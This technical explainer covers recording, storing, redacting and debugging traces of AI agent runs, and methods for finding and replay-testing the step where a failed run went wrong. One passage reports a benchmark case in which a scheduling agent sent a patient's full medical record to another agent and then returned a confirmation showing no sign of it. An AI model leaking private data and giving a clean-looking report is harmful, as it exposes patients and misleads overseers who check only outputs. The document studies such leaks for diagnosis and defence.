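1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 1,000 × (200 × 201 / 2) = 20,100,000 tokens.

Storing only what each step added takes 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 tokens, about a hundredth as much. The gap widens as the run gets longer, because the total for full inputs grows with the square of the number of steps, while the total for additions grows in proportion to it. At roughly four bytes per token, the full inputs take about 80 megabytes and the additions 0.8 megabytes. A company with 100,000 such runs a day would store about 8 terabytes daily if it kept the full inputs and 80 gigabytes if it kept only the additions.

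OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the chat history given to the model. A program that fills in this field for every model call therefore stores the full input each time, perhaps without its developer having considered the cost.

If the log stores only what each step adds to the input, a developer can rebuild the input at any step by joining the additions up to that point. This works only if the harness never removes anything, but some harnesses, such as Codex, shorten long conversations. Suppose that after step 100 the harness replaces the first 100,000 tokens with a 5,000-token summary. The input at step 101 is then 6,000 tokens, but joining all the additions would produce 101,000.

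This error could easily lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the customer gave the order number at step 3 and the summary left it out, the agent no longer had the number at step 101. The rebuilt input would still contain the number, so the developer would blame the model for ignoring information it did not have. To prevent this, each time the harness shortens the context, it has to record the step, what it removed and the exact text it put in its place. It has to record the same details when it cuts a tool result to fit.

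The recording software can shorten inputs too. OpenTelemetry allows this software to let users filter or truncate the messages it saves, so the "input" field in a trace may contain less than the model received.

To check later that an input has been rebuilt exactly, a developer can save a cryptographic hash of each full input during the run. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. If the rebuilt input's hash matches the saved one, the developer has the exact input. The hashes take little storage, at 32 bytes each or 6.4 kilobytes for a 200-step run. Restarting the run from a given step would also require the files and data the agent was working with at that point.

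### Keeping a sample of runs

A company can also save space by keeping only some of its runs. If 50 of its 100,000 daily runs fail seriously and it keeps a random 5%, it stores 5,000 runs, including 2.5 of the failures on average (50 × 0.05). On about one day in thirteen, it will keep none of them (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

The chances are worse for any particular kind of failure. If five of the 50 failures share a cause, the company has about a 23% chance of keeping a trace of at least one of them on a given day. Dapper's engineers could work with traces of one request in thousands because a slow service delays many requests in much the same way. If this company kept one run in 1,000, it would keep a trace of a serious failure about once every 20 days.

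Software that records a random sample of runs can decide at the start of each run whether to record it, because the decision doesn't depend on how the run turns out. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available at that point for sampling decisions, including the type of operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address, but none of them indicates whether the run will fail.

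The alternative is to record every run temporarily and decide whether to keep it after it ends, when the software can check for exceptions, timeouts, unusual costs or repeated calls. If 20 of the 50 failures raise an exception and 30 end normally, a rule that keeps every run with an exception will retain all 20. A 5% sample of the other runs will add 1.5 of the remaining 30 on average. The total rises from 2.5 to 21.5, but the company keeps no more of the failures that end normally than before, because the rule doesn't detect them.

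The refund run is one of those. A rule to keep any trace with identical repeated calls would have saved it, but only if someone had written that rule beforehand. Without the rule, there is a 95% chance that the trace is gone when the customer complains a week later.

The company can do better by keeping every run for a fixed period and sampling only afterwards. At 80 gigabytes a day, thirty days of runs take up 2.4 terabytes, which many companies can afford to store. Thirty days is also long enough for most customers to notice a missing refund, but it would have been too short for the Medicare access, which OpenAI's security team documented 54 days after it happened.

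The company should also record why it kept each trace. Traces kept because the run raised an exception are useful for debugging, but anyone who mistook them for a random sample would greatly overestimate the failure rate.

### Private data and the cost of removing it

A company holds whatever customers typed and tools returned for as long as it keeps the traces. OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. Its conventions for agent spans leave out input messages and system instructions unless a user turns them on. A trace without message and tool content still has names, timings and token counts. For the refund run, it would show five order lookups and no refund, but not the swapped digits.

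Recording messages between agents, which the survey found is done inconsistently, captures even more private data. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) built 1,000 test scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each containing private fields and a list of which ones the task required. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a setup where a coordinating agent handed work to others, and checked 4,979 traces for private fields the task did not require.

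| Where El Yagoubi and colleagues looked | Share of traces with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these | 68.9% |

The paper also describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation that showed no sign of the disclosure. A company that checked only the confirmation would have concluded that the system protected the patient's data.

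The paper states that checks of final outputs miss 41.7% of violations, but this figure appears to be the difference between 68.9% and 27.2%, which is the share of all traces that leaked only internally. Those traces make up about 61% of the traces with a leak, which fits the paper's statement elsewhere that such checks miss the majority.

In their benchmark, El Yagoubi and colleagues count a private field as leaked when one agent sends it unnecessarily to another in the same system, even if no outsider reads it. Such a leak can do more harm once a trace copies the message into a database that developers, contractors and an outside tracing company can search, though many companies would consider the original message untidy but harmless. The benchmark includes logs as a possible channel for leaks, but its large-scale results do not measure them. The models tested are also old by now, and newer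 ones may share less.

Redaction, which removes or replaces private details, reduces this risk but can destroy evidence. Suppose the shop replaces every order number in its traces with "[ORDER]". The customer's message then reads "refund [ORDER]" and the tool call looks up "[ORDER]", so the agent appears to have used the right number, and the developer can't see that it used the wrong one.

A better method gives each value its own stand-in. Order 48127 becomes "ORDER-A" throughout the trace and 48172 becomes "ORDER-B". A developer can see that the agent looked up the wrong order, though not that it swapped two digits. The software should derive the stand-ins with a secret key, because otherwise anyone could test all 100,000 five-digit numbers to find the match. Names and illnesses in free text are harder to replace because the software has to recognise them first.

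Existing filters may not help much with traces. El Yagoubi and colleagues note that products such as Lakera Guard remove personal details from text before it reaches users, but do not inspect messages between agents. A company that has such a filter still needs to redact its traces separately.

A company can also store the sensitive text separately, with fewer people allowed to read it and an earlier deletion date, and keep only a link to it in the trace. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) describes an open specification that does something similar for code. It links each change in a codebase to the conversation with the agent that produced it, without copying the conversation into the record. Cognition, which makes coding agents, says this keeps personal data out of the record and avoids storing conversations that can be very long. The link is useful only while someone keeps the conversation,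 which may be gone by the time a developer investigates an old bug.

### The delay before a trace is ready

A trace may also arrive too late for its intended use. OpenAI builds its service's traces after a turn ends, and the agent's answer can appear before the trace does. Token counts can arrive even later and may change. The turn in the worked example took 97 seconds, so a monitor that relied on the finished trace could not have intervened while the agent was working. If an agent worked for several hours in one turn, the monitor would have to wait hours for the trace.

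The service offers separate live events that show the agent's progress. To stop a run, a developer needs those events or code in the harness that checks each tool call before running it.

The delay also affects anyone who copies traces to another system. An export contains only the traces that are ready when it is requested, and does not add later ones automatically. A nightly export that runs while an agent is still working will therefore miss the current turn, and the copy will stay incomplete unless the developer requests another export.

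## Finding the step where a failed run went wrong

The trace of a failed run usually contains the mistake that caused the failure, but a developer still has to find it among dozens of other steps. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent or step responsible. Developers can do this by hand, and since 2025 researchers have also built methods to automate it. In most published tests, the newer methods identify the exact step in 25% to 60% of runs.

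### Reading a trace backwards

Suppose a manager asks an agent how many orders the company's Lyon shop shipped in March. The agent answers 412, but the correct number is 437. The trace has six steps:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the sales files | march_draft.csv, march_final.csv |
| 2 | Open march_draft.csv | 1,950 rows of orders |
| 3 | Count Lyon rows where "shipped" is "yes" | Error: no column named "shipped" |
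| 4 | List the column names | order, shop, status, date |
| 5 | Count Lyon rows where "status" is "shipped" | 412 |
| 6 | none | Answer to the manager: 412 |

A developer who reads from the top will notice the error message at step 3 and may well stop there. It is safer to start at the end:

1. Start from the wrong result. The agent reported 412 orders instead of 437.
2. Trace back what the result depended on. The answer repeats the count from step 5, which depends on a query and a file. The query is correct. The agent chose the file at step 2, from a list that was complete.
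3. Separate the first error in this chain from its consequences. Steps 5 and 6 are wrong only because of step 2. The error at step 3 is outside the chain, because the agent corrected the column name and the final count doesn't use the failed query.
4. Compare the trace with a successful run of the same task. Suppose that in another run the agent opened march_final.csv, got the same column error and answered 437. The column error can't explain the failure, since it also occurred in a run that succeeded.

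Two runs of the same agent often differ in harmless ways, such as the order in which they open files, so a difference between them might not explain why one failed.

In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to label more than 3,000 runs by coding agents. For each failed run, they started from the failing test, found the step that produced the error and looked for the earlier decision that had led to it. They repeated this until the earlier steps contained no error, or until the cause was unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions. Each annotator worked on all the runs of a given task, from 15 combinations of model and harness, which made it easier to compare how different agents had approached it. Annotators could also consult a reference solution.

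### What makes an error decisive

The decisive error is the step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ′ be the run that results from replacing a mistake at step t with a correct action, while leaving the earlier steps unchanged. The mistake is decisive if

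Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

In the Lyon run, opening the final file at step 2 would have led to the answer 437. Using the right column name at step 3 would have saved a step, but the answer would still have been 412. Step 2 is therefore the decisive error, although the first visible error is at step 3.

A harmless mistake can also come before the decisive error. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a coordinating agent had trouble with a web-browsing agent and recovered by switching to one that reads files. The run became unrecoverable only later, after the coordinator invented a file or path. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had marked the earlier problem as the cause. Barke and colleagues instead look for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. Their annotators mark every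 failure in the trace, including those the agent later fixes, before choosing the critical one.

### How well people read failed traces

This work is slow even for specialists. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per trace on average, or 62.5 hours for 170 failed runs. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84.3 hours on 184 runs. When an agent had failed to find a fact online, the expert had to visit the same websites to check whether the fact was there.

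There is little evidence about how well ordinary developers find the step where a run went wrong. In Joshi's *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), ten developers and ten people in non-technical jobs tried to explain failures of a coding agent. Each participant saw one failure as a raw trace, another with an explanation from a general-purpose model, and a third as a structured report with a diagram and recommended fixes.

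| What participants received | Developers: time | Developers: right cause | Others: time | Others: right cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 8.4 min | 42% | 12.8 min | 18% |
| Trace and model explanation | 5.2 min | 68% | 7.1 min | 52% |
| Structured report | 3.0 min | 89% | 4.2 min | 76% |

It is plausible that most people do badly with a raw trace, but the study's exact figures deserve little weight. The study is small, its only author built the reporting system, and each participant saw one failure in each format. The paper is also inconsistent, since one table classes one failure out of 32 as a planning failure, while the discussion puts the share at 43.8%. Participants proposed better fixes after reading the structured report, but the report had already recommended some.

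### Asking a model to read the trace

The simplest way to automate the work is to give the trace to a model judge. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions:

- The judge reads the whole trace and names the responsible agent and step.
- The judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- The judge says which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

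To test them, they built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems. The other is Magentic-One, which Microsoft researchers built by hand and which accounts for 58 of the runs. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files and other tools. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues' best scores were 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the exact step. These are averages of tests with and without the correct answer to the original question. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, give separate scores for the two conditions, with GPT-4o as the judge:

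| Method | Agent, answer withheld | Agent, answer supplied | Step, answer withheld | Step, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 23.7% | – | 14.4% | – |
| Whole trace | 51.9% | 54.6% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| One step at a time | 28.1% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 19.7% |
| Repeated halving | 32.0% | 46.5% | 13.5% | 18.6% |

When they weren't given the correct answer, all three methods found the exact step less often than random guessing would. The whole-trace judge still named the right agent about half the time, but a system has few agents, and a judge can score well by naming whichever one is usually at fault. A developer who knows only that the coordinator made a mistake may still have to read most of the trace.

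Error messages mislead judges as well as people. In an example from Ge and colleagues, Magentic-One had to find a figure in a university paper. At step 3 it searched the web with an inaccurate description and got the wrong results, and at step 21 it ran nearly the same search again. The judge instead identified step 11 as the error, where the agent had tried to read a file and got a "file not found" message.

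For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience of software engineering and debugging marked every error in 148 traces, not just the decisive one, and found 841. Each label records the error's category, location, evidence and impact, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which uses the same traces. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to get both the category and the location right. This score isn't comparable with those on Who&When, because a judge can find the decisive error in a TRAIL trace and still miss several others.

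### Narrowing the search first

Long tool outputs make a judge's work harder. In the coding runs that Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, collected, tool outputs account for about three-quarters of the text, and the average trace has 52 steps. Their method, TrajAudit, reduces what the judge has to read:

1. A model reads the failing test and its error message, then names the phase of the work most likely to be at fault.
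2. A program hides every tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error", "fail" or "exception".
3. An investigator agent reads the shortened trace along with the suggestion from the first stage. It can open any hidden output before it names a step.

The program could hide important evidence. In the Lyon run, it would hide the list of files from step 1, which shows that a final version existed. It would keep the misleading column error at step 3 because that output contains the word "Error". The investigator could open the file list, but only if it identified the list as possibly important.

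On average, though, hiding outputs helped. TrajAudit identified the exact step in 52.0% of 102 failed coding runs, compared with 38.2% when Wang and colleagues removed the hiding stage. Without the initial suggestion about the phase, the score was 34.3%. The full method used more tokens, about 138,000 per run compared with 86,000 without hiding, perhaps because the investigator reopened outputs.

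A developer who uses such a filter can reduce the danger by working backwards from the wrong result and opening every hidden output it depended on.

### Checking rules at each step

A model judge may notice a mistake more easily if someone has already stated what should be true. AgentRx therefore writes rules for a run and checks each step against them. Some rules come from the tool descriptions and any company policy, and apply throughout the run. A model writes others as it works through the trace, using only the task and the steps so far.

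Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. For the refund agent that swapped two digits, a rule might require that whenever the agent looks up an order, the order number appears in the customer's message. The first lookup breaks this rule, and AgentRx would record both numbers as evidence. Ordinary code can check this kind of rule, while a model checks rules that depend on meaning, such as one requiring the agent to understand a reply correctly.

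A judge then receives the task, the trace, the broken rules and a checklist of failure types. It chooses the first step whose broken rules are enough to explain the failure. It can ignore a broken rule, since an agent can break one without harming the result.

Adding the broken rules raised exact-step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% on 39 failed runs by a retail-service agent, and from 51.9% to 61.5% on 45 runs from earlier research datasets. On 44 Magentic-One runs, accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 34.1%. On 42 runs that diagnosed faults in cloud services, AgentRx's best score, 82.5%, came from a version that used the checklist without the broken rules, while the judge alone scored 80.2%. Those runs have a median of three steps, so there are few steps to search.

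Rules can also flag a consequence of the error instead of its cause. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinator planned its next steps as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a much later step, step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent. The block did break a rule, but the run had already gone wrong.

AgentRx also costs more than a plain judge. With GPT-5, Barke and colleagues paid about $0.05 per run for the judge alone and $0.18 for a version of AgentRx that writes all the rules at once. Writing the rules step by step usually gives better results on long traces.

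AgentScope, from Bi, Gao and colleagues' *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), uses rules that its developers wrote in advance. It works in three stages:

1. It turns the trace into a graph. Each point in the graph is a step, with a summary of its purpose, reasoning, action and result, and links show which steps depend on which.
2. It checks the graph for ten types of failure, such as a repeated loop, missing information or an action that contradicts the agent's stated intention. A model usually decides whether a rule has been broken, and AgentScope keeps every suspect it finds.
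3. A judge compares the suspects and chooses the one that best explains the final result.

Keeping several suspected steps until the end lets the judge compare an early mistake with its later effects. A wrong summary in the first stage can still cause errors in every check that relies on it. The checks take from about 25 seconds for a four-step trace to 750 seconds for a 120-step trace. The check for loops takes the longest because it compares pairs of trace segments.

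### Building a hierarchy of stages

Li and colleagues' CodeTracer, a tool for coding agents, groups steps by whether they changed anything. Suppose an agent reads six files, edits one and runs the tests. Reading doesn't change the code, so the six reads stay together in one branch of a tree. The edit starts a new branch, which also includes the test run. Each step has a short summary, so a model can look through the edits to find where the code went wrong and read the details only in the branches that seem relevant. The model returns the stage responsible, the wrong steps within it and the supporting evidence.

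Because CodeTracer can name several steps, Li and colleagues score it by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the named steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of the wrong steps that it names. With GPT-5, CodeTracer reached 45.0% precision and 51.5% recall. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 48.0%, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5 reading the records directly, and it used about half as many tokens. F1 does not measure the share of runs in which CodeTracer found the decisive step.

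The tree is most useful when an agent changes things as it works. Every tool call in the Lyon run only reads data, so the whole run would fall into one branch and the tree wouldn't help the developer.

### Comparing many runs

An agent may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. Ge and colleagues' method, FAMAS, uses this variation. It repeats the failed task 20 times and marks each run as a success or a failure. A model converts the traces into short descriptions of what each agent did and what resulted, then groups descriptions that mean the same thing. FAMAS then scores each action in the original failed run by how strongly it is associated with failure.

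Programmers have long used this idea to find faults in ordinary code. One common formula is the Ochiai score:

score = failed runs containing the action / √(all failed runs × all runs containing the action)

Suppose there are 10 failed and 10 successful runs. An action that appears in 8 failures and 2 successes scores 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.80. An action that appears in all 20 runs scores 10 / √(10 × 20) = 0.71. The method therefore ranks the first action as more suspicious, although the second appears in more failures.

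The score works less well if the failures have different causes. An action that appears in five failures and no successes is a strong candidate for the cause of those five, but it scores 5 / √(10 × 5) = 0.71, the same as the action that appears in every run. If the agent never succeeds, the formula gives the highest score to whichever action appears in the most runs.

FAMAS's own formula starts from a different score, called Kulczynski2. This is the average of two shares: the share of failed runs that contain the action, and the share of runs containing the action that failed. In the example, the two actions score 0.80 and 0.75. FAMAS then makes three changes:

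- If an action occurs f times in a run, that run counts as 0.9^(f−1) instead of 1. Three occurrences count as 0.81.
- If the action occurs f times in the original failed run, FAMAS multiplies its score by 1 + log(f), where the logarithm has base 1/0.9.
- It multiplies the score again according to how much of the agent's activity the action makes up, and how many of the agent's runs contain it. Each of these factors lies between 1 and 2.

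With the published settings, the second change multiplies the score of an action that occurs twice in the failed run by about 7.6. An action that occurs once can score at most 4, but one that occurs twice in every run scores at least 11 when there are 10 failures and 10 successes. A harmless habit such as rereading the plan could therefore outrank the real cause. In the web-search example, however, the agent did repeat the bad search. On Who&When, FAMAS's formula found the exact step in 29.3% of runs, compared with 21.7% for the Ochiai score, so repetition seems to have been a good clue in those traces.

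Repeating a task also takes time and money. FAMAS took 105 minutes per diagnosis on average. Wang and colleagues estimate that a coding run costs nearly a dollar, so 20 repeats would cost almost $20. A run that issues refunds can be repeated safely only in a test system where no money moves.

### How accurate the methods are

The following scores come from different sets of runs, so they can't be used as a ranking. "Answer" means the correct answer to the original task or, for TrajAudit, a reference solution in code. Agent scores are from tests that didn't provide the answer.

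| Method and model | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step, answer withheld | Right step, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace judge, GPT-4o (2025) | 184 from Who&When | 51.9% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| FAMAS, Qwen2.5-72B (2025) | 184 from Who&When | 57.6% | 29.3% | – |
| AgentScope, DeepSeek-V3.2 (2026) | 126 from generated systems in Who&When | – | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| AgentScope, DeepSeek-V3.2 (2026) | 58 from Magentic-One in Who&When | – | 25.9% | 24.1% |
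| AgentRx, GPT-5 (2026) | 44 from Magentic-One | 71.2% | 36.4% | – |
| TrajAudit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2026) | 102 coding runs | one agent only | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| TrajAudit, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 102 coding runs | one agent only | 55.9% | – |

A method tested under "withheld" conditions may still have had help. FAMAS requires a success or failure label for each repeated run, and producing those labels usually takes the correct answer or a reliable test. TrajAudit receives the failing test and its error message. A team can supply this information while developing an agent, but often can't after a customer complains.

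Giving the judge a reference solution makes surprisingly little difference to the newer methods. TrajAudit's score fell from 52.0% to 49.0%, or by three runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solution draws the judge's attention to the final code and away from an earlier mistake in planning. With so few runs, the drop could also be due to chance.

Some of the progress since 2025 comes from newer models. On the generated systems in Who&When, Bi and colleagues found that a judge reading one step at a time, without the answer, scored 15.1% with GPT-4o and 34.1% with DeepSeek-V3.2. AgentScope raised the DeepSeek-V3.2 score by only 2.4 points. It helped more on the longer Magentic-One traces, where it raised that model's score from 15.5% to 25.9%. But newer models aren't always better at this work. On the generated systems, AgentScope scored lower with GPT-5.1 than with GPT-4o.

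Bi and colleagues also report a much higher figure for AgentScope on the generated systems, 77.8%, but this counts an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the labelled one. A random guess finds the exact step in these traces about 19% of the time, which suggests that they typically have around five steps. In a five-step trace, a judge that always named step 3 would always be counted as correct. The same allowance is more meaningful for TrajAudit, because its traces are about ten times as long. TrajAudit came within three steps in 65.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would save a developer a lot of reading.

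### Disagreement about the right step

All these scores treat the annotators' choice as correct, but the annotators were often unsure themselves. In Who&When, each of the three experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, and they had to discuss some labels to resolve disagreements. Other teams report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators reached 0.78 on TrajAudit's runs before discussion, and Li and colleagues report 0.73 for a sample of their runs. This agreement is high enough to make the labels useful, but an automated method can still lose marks for a choice that a careful expert might have made.

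The choice of runs can make agreement look higher than it would be in practice. Wang and colleagues kept only 102 of 364 suitable failures, those with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests might have several causes. TrajAudit's scores therefore apply to failures that are easier than usual to attribute to one step.

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by planting the error themselves. Bi and colleagues built AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs, by inserting mistakes that made successful runs fail. AgentScope found the exact step in up to 35.0% of these runs, while the simpler judges found it in at most 17.8%. However, the inserted mistakes belong to the same ten types that AgentScope checks for, which gives it an advantage, and real failures may be of other types.

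People who agree on what happened in a run may still choose different steps as the point where it went wrong. In the Lyon run, the mistake begins at step 2, produces a wrong number at step 5 and reaches the manager at step 6. Bi and colleagues found that Who&When usually marks the first step in such a chain, while AgentScope with GPT-5.1 often chose a later step, where the agent checked or submitted its answer. The benchmark counts the later choice as an error. A developer might find the later step more useful, because a check before step 6 could catch many other mistakes too.

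Some failed runs have no single cause. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in their 44 Magentic-One runs, an average of almost seven per run, though the agents recovered from some. Huo and colleagues list finding the root cause in long traces among the field's open problems.

Suppose the Lyon agent had opened the draft file and also left express orders out of its count. Correcting only one of these mistakes would still give the wrong answer, so neither is decisive on a strict reading of the definition. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by allowing the later steps to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Step 2 then becomes decisive, because the corrected run would also include the express orders. But if every later step becomes correct, almost any early mistake can count as decisive, including one the agent had recovered from.

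A developer can test a suspected step by changing it and running the agent again from that point. If the run had two independent mistakes, it would fail again after the developer corrected one of them, even though that mistake was part of the problem.

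## Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

A diagnosis based on reading a trace is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnosis that failed such a test. A group of agents had to find a train's scheduled arrival time, and a model that read the trace attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file. The researchers' software restarted the run and told the agent to open the file. The agent opened it, as it had already done in the original run, and the run still failed.

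### Comparing changed and unchanged continuations

Replay means restarting a run from a saved step, with or without a change. A proper test takes four steps:

1. Restore the state just before the suspected step, including the conversation so far and the files, data or web page the agent was using.
2. Change one thing, such as the arguments of a tool call.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end with the same model and settings, and check the result. Do this several times.
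4. Restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action and let it continue the same number of times.

The unchanged continuations are needed because a model's output is partly random, so an agent may recover from a mistake on a second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call them a "paired placebo" and measure a change by the difference between two success rates:

effect = share of changed continuations that succeed − share of unchanged continuations that succeed

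In the Lyon run, the agent opened a draft sales file at step 2 and reported 412 orders instead of 437. Suppose a developer restores the state before step 2, opens the final file and runs 20 continuations from there. The agent answers 437 in 13 of them. In the other seven, it also opens the draft and mixes the two files. The developer then restores the state again, opens the draft as in the original run and runs another 20 continuations. In four of these, the agent notices the word "draft" in the file name, switches files and answers correctly.

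| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final file opened at step 2 | 13 | 7 |
| Draft opened at step 2, as before | 4 | 16 |

The difference is 65% − 20% = 45 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the change had no effect. In that case, the 17 successes would fall at random among the 40 continuations, and the probability that exactly four fall in the unchanged group is

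C(20,4) × C(20,13) / C(40,17) ≈ 0.0042,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the splits with fewer than four gives 0.0048. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this, for a two-sided p of about 0.01. The change almost certainly helped, but 20 continuations per group don't measure its effect precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 66 points.

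One successful replay proves little. If replays succeed 20% of the time without any change, a useless change will also appear to work 20% of the time. In three replays, it will appear to work at least once 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) and at least twice 10% of the time.

The control replay has to start from the same step as the changed replay, because the chance of recovery varies along a run. Canale and Soulis selected failed runs that almost never recovered (3.5% of the time on average) when replayed unchanged from just before the agent's first irreversible action. When they replayed the same runs unchanged from randomly chosen steps, 27.7% succeeded.

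A developer can also go back to just before the mistake and let the agent choose again. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) compares this with continuing after the mistake. If at least half the continuations after the mistake succeed, it classes the error as recoverable. If at most a quarter succeed, but at least half do when the agent chooses again, the error is "irreversible-but-avoidable". The paper classes all other cases as ambiguous, which is sensible when each group contains only a few runs.

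Intermittent failures are the hardest to test. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeatable failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, a fairly reliable agent model, on 70 simulated tasks. They found three, and when they replayed those runs without changes, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. A developer would need at least 75 continuations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from 80% to 95%.

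### Three kinds of replay

"Replay" can mean three different things, which need different records and answer different questions.

| Kind of replay | What it requires | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Show the recorded outputs again | A complete trace | What happened, and how changed harness code handles the same outputs |
| Call the model again on the recorded input | The exact input, tool descriptions, model version and settings | How often the model makes a given choice, and whether a new prompt alters it |
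| Rerun the tools as well | All of that, plus restored files and data and safe access to outside services | Whether a change alters the final result |

Replaying recorded outputs takes almost no compute and works well for bugs in ordinary code. In the Oslo run, the payment tool's parser dropped the card's expiry date. A developer could test a corrected parser on the recorded tool call without calling the model or the payment service.

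Calling the model again tests a single decision. The developer could call it 20 times with the recorded input from step 2 of the Lyon run and count how often it picks the draft, then repeat the test with a line about final versions added to the instructions. This would measure the added line's effect on the choice of file but not on the answer, because the agent might still go wrong later.

To test a diagnosis, the developer has to rerun the tools, and a list of messages is not enough to do that. Ma and colleagues could not replay the failure logs published in Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, because the logs contained only the agents' messages. They had to run the tasks again and save the state at every step.

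*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the state from the trace instead. Its tool, SymTrace, reruns the agent program from the beginning. Each time the program calls the model or a tool, SymTrace checks that the request matches the recorded one and returns the saved result. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops. At the chosen step, SymTrace applies the change and lets the program make live calls again. The agents reach that step with the same history as before, but the developer still has to restore any outside data the agents had altered.

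### What may have changed since the original run

Setting a model's temperature (the control for randomness) to zero does not make an agent repeatable. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each at this setting. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original runs had at least one failed rerun. A developer who changed a prompt and then saw one of these tasks fail might wrongly blame the new prompt.

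Returning recorded results for the early steps removes some of this variation. On 536 failed runs, SymTrace, which reuses results this way, reproduced the original failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for full reruns. It reproduced 52.4% of the failures in all three attempts, while full reruns did so for 41.4%. In most cases, SymTrace had only two or three recorded events to reuse before the suspected step, and it helped more when it had more of them. A model judged whether two failures were the same, and the researchers found some errors when they checked a sample of its judgments.

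The provider may have replaced the model since the original run. If both groups of continuations use the new model, the comparison is still fair, but its result applies to the new model. If most of the unchanged continuations now succeed, the developer can no longer test what caused the old failure.

Websites may also respond differently during a replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia's interface answered normally during the original run but returned code 429, "too many requests", during the replay. Replaying a run dozens of times can provoke such a block. If a developer runs all the unchanged continuations first, the block may affect only the changed ones and make a good change look useless. Alternating between the groups reduces this risk. Running more replays won't fix the problem, because, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out, averaging generally cannot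 remove a systematic shift. Returning the saved page works only while the agent requests the same page, and after a change it may request one that the trace doesn't contain.

Some actions can't be undone. If an agent e-mailed a customer at step 8 and the suspected error is at step 5, each continuation from step 5 may send another e-mail. The developer has to replace the mail tool with a stand-in that stores the message and reports success. A replay also can't restore the original time. The seat hold in the Oslo run was valid for 30 minutes, so a replay from step 3 the next day would fail because the hold would have expired.

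Canale and Soulis avoid these difficulties by simulating an online shop's back office, where refunds and e-mails change only simulated data. Before each test, their software repeats the recorded actions and checks that every result matches the recording. A company could simulate its own order system in the same way, but it would have more trouble simulating its customers or the web.

### Replaying by hand with AGDebugger

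Epperson, Fourney and colleagues built AGDebugger, which lets a developer edit and replay a run by hand (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025). They first interviewed five developers at Microsoft. To test a change, these developers had to restart the whole run and wait for it to reach the point of failure, and sometimes the error didn't recur.

AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message. When a developer edits an old message, it restores the state saved at that point and continues in a new branch, leaving the original run intact. A chart shows the branches side by side. For the web-browsing agent, it saves only the page's address and scroll position, because the full state of a live web page is probably impossible to restore. Epperson and colleagues call this a "good enough" policy.

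To test the tool, six participants looked for errors in two failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of five agents. They worked once with the full tool and once with a version that had no replay or chart. One run's task was to find how many at-bats a certain baseball player had in 1977, and its trace contained 71 messages. Participants spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything, and described the errors equally well with either version. Five of the six preferred the full tool.

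Eight other participants received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They mostly gave the agents more detailed instructions, simplified a request or changed the plan. Two of the eight succeeded. Participants nonetheless rated the ability to go back and edit messages 4.9 out of 5, the highest score for any feature.

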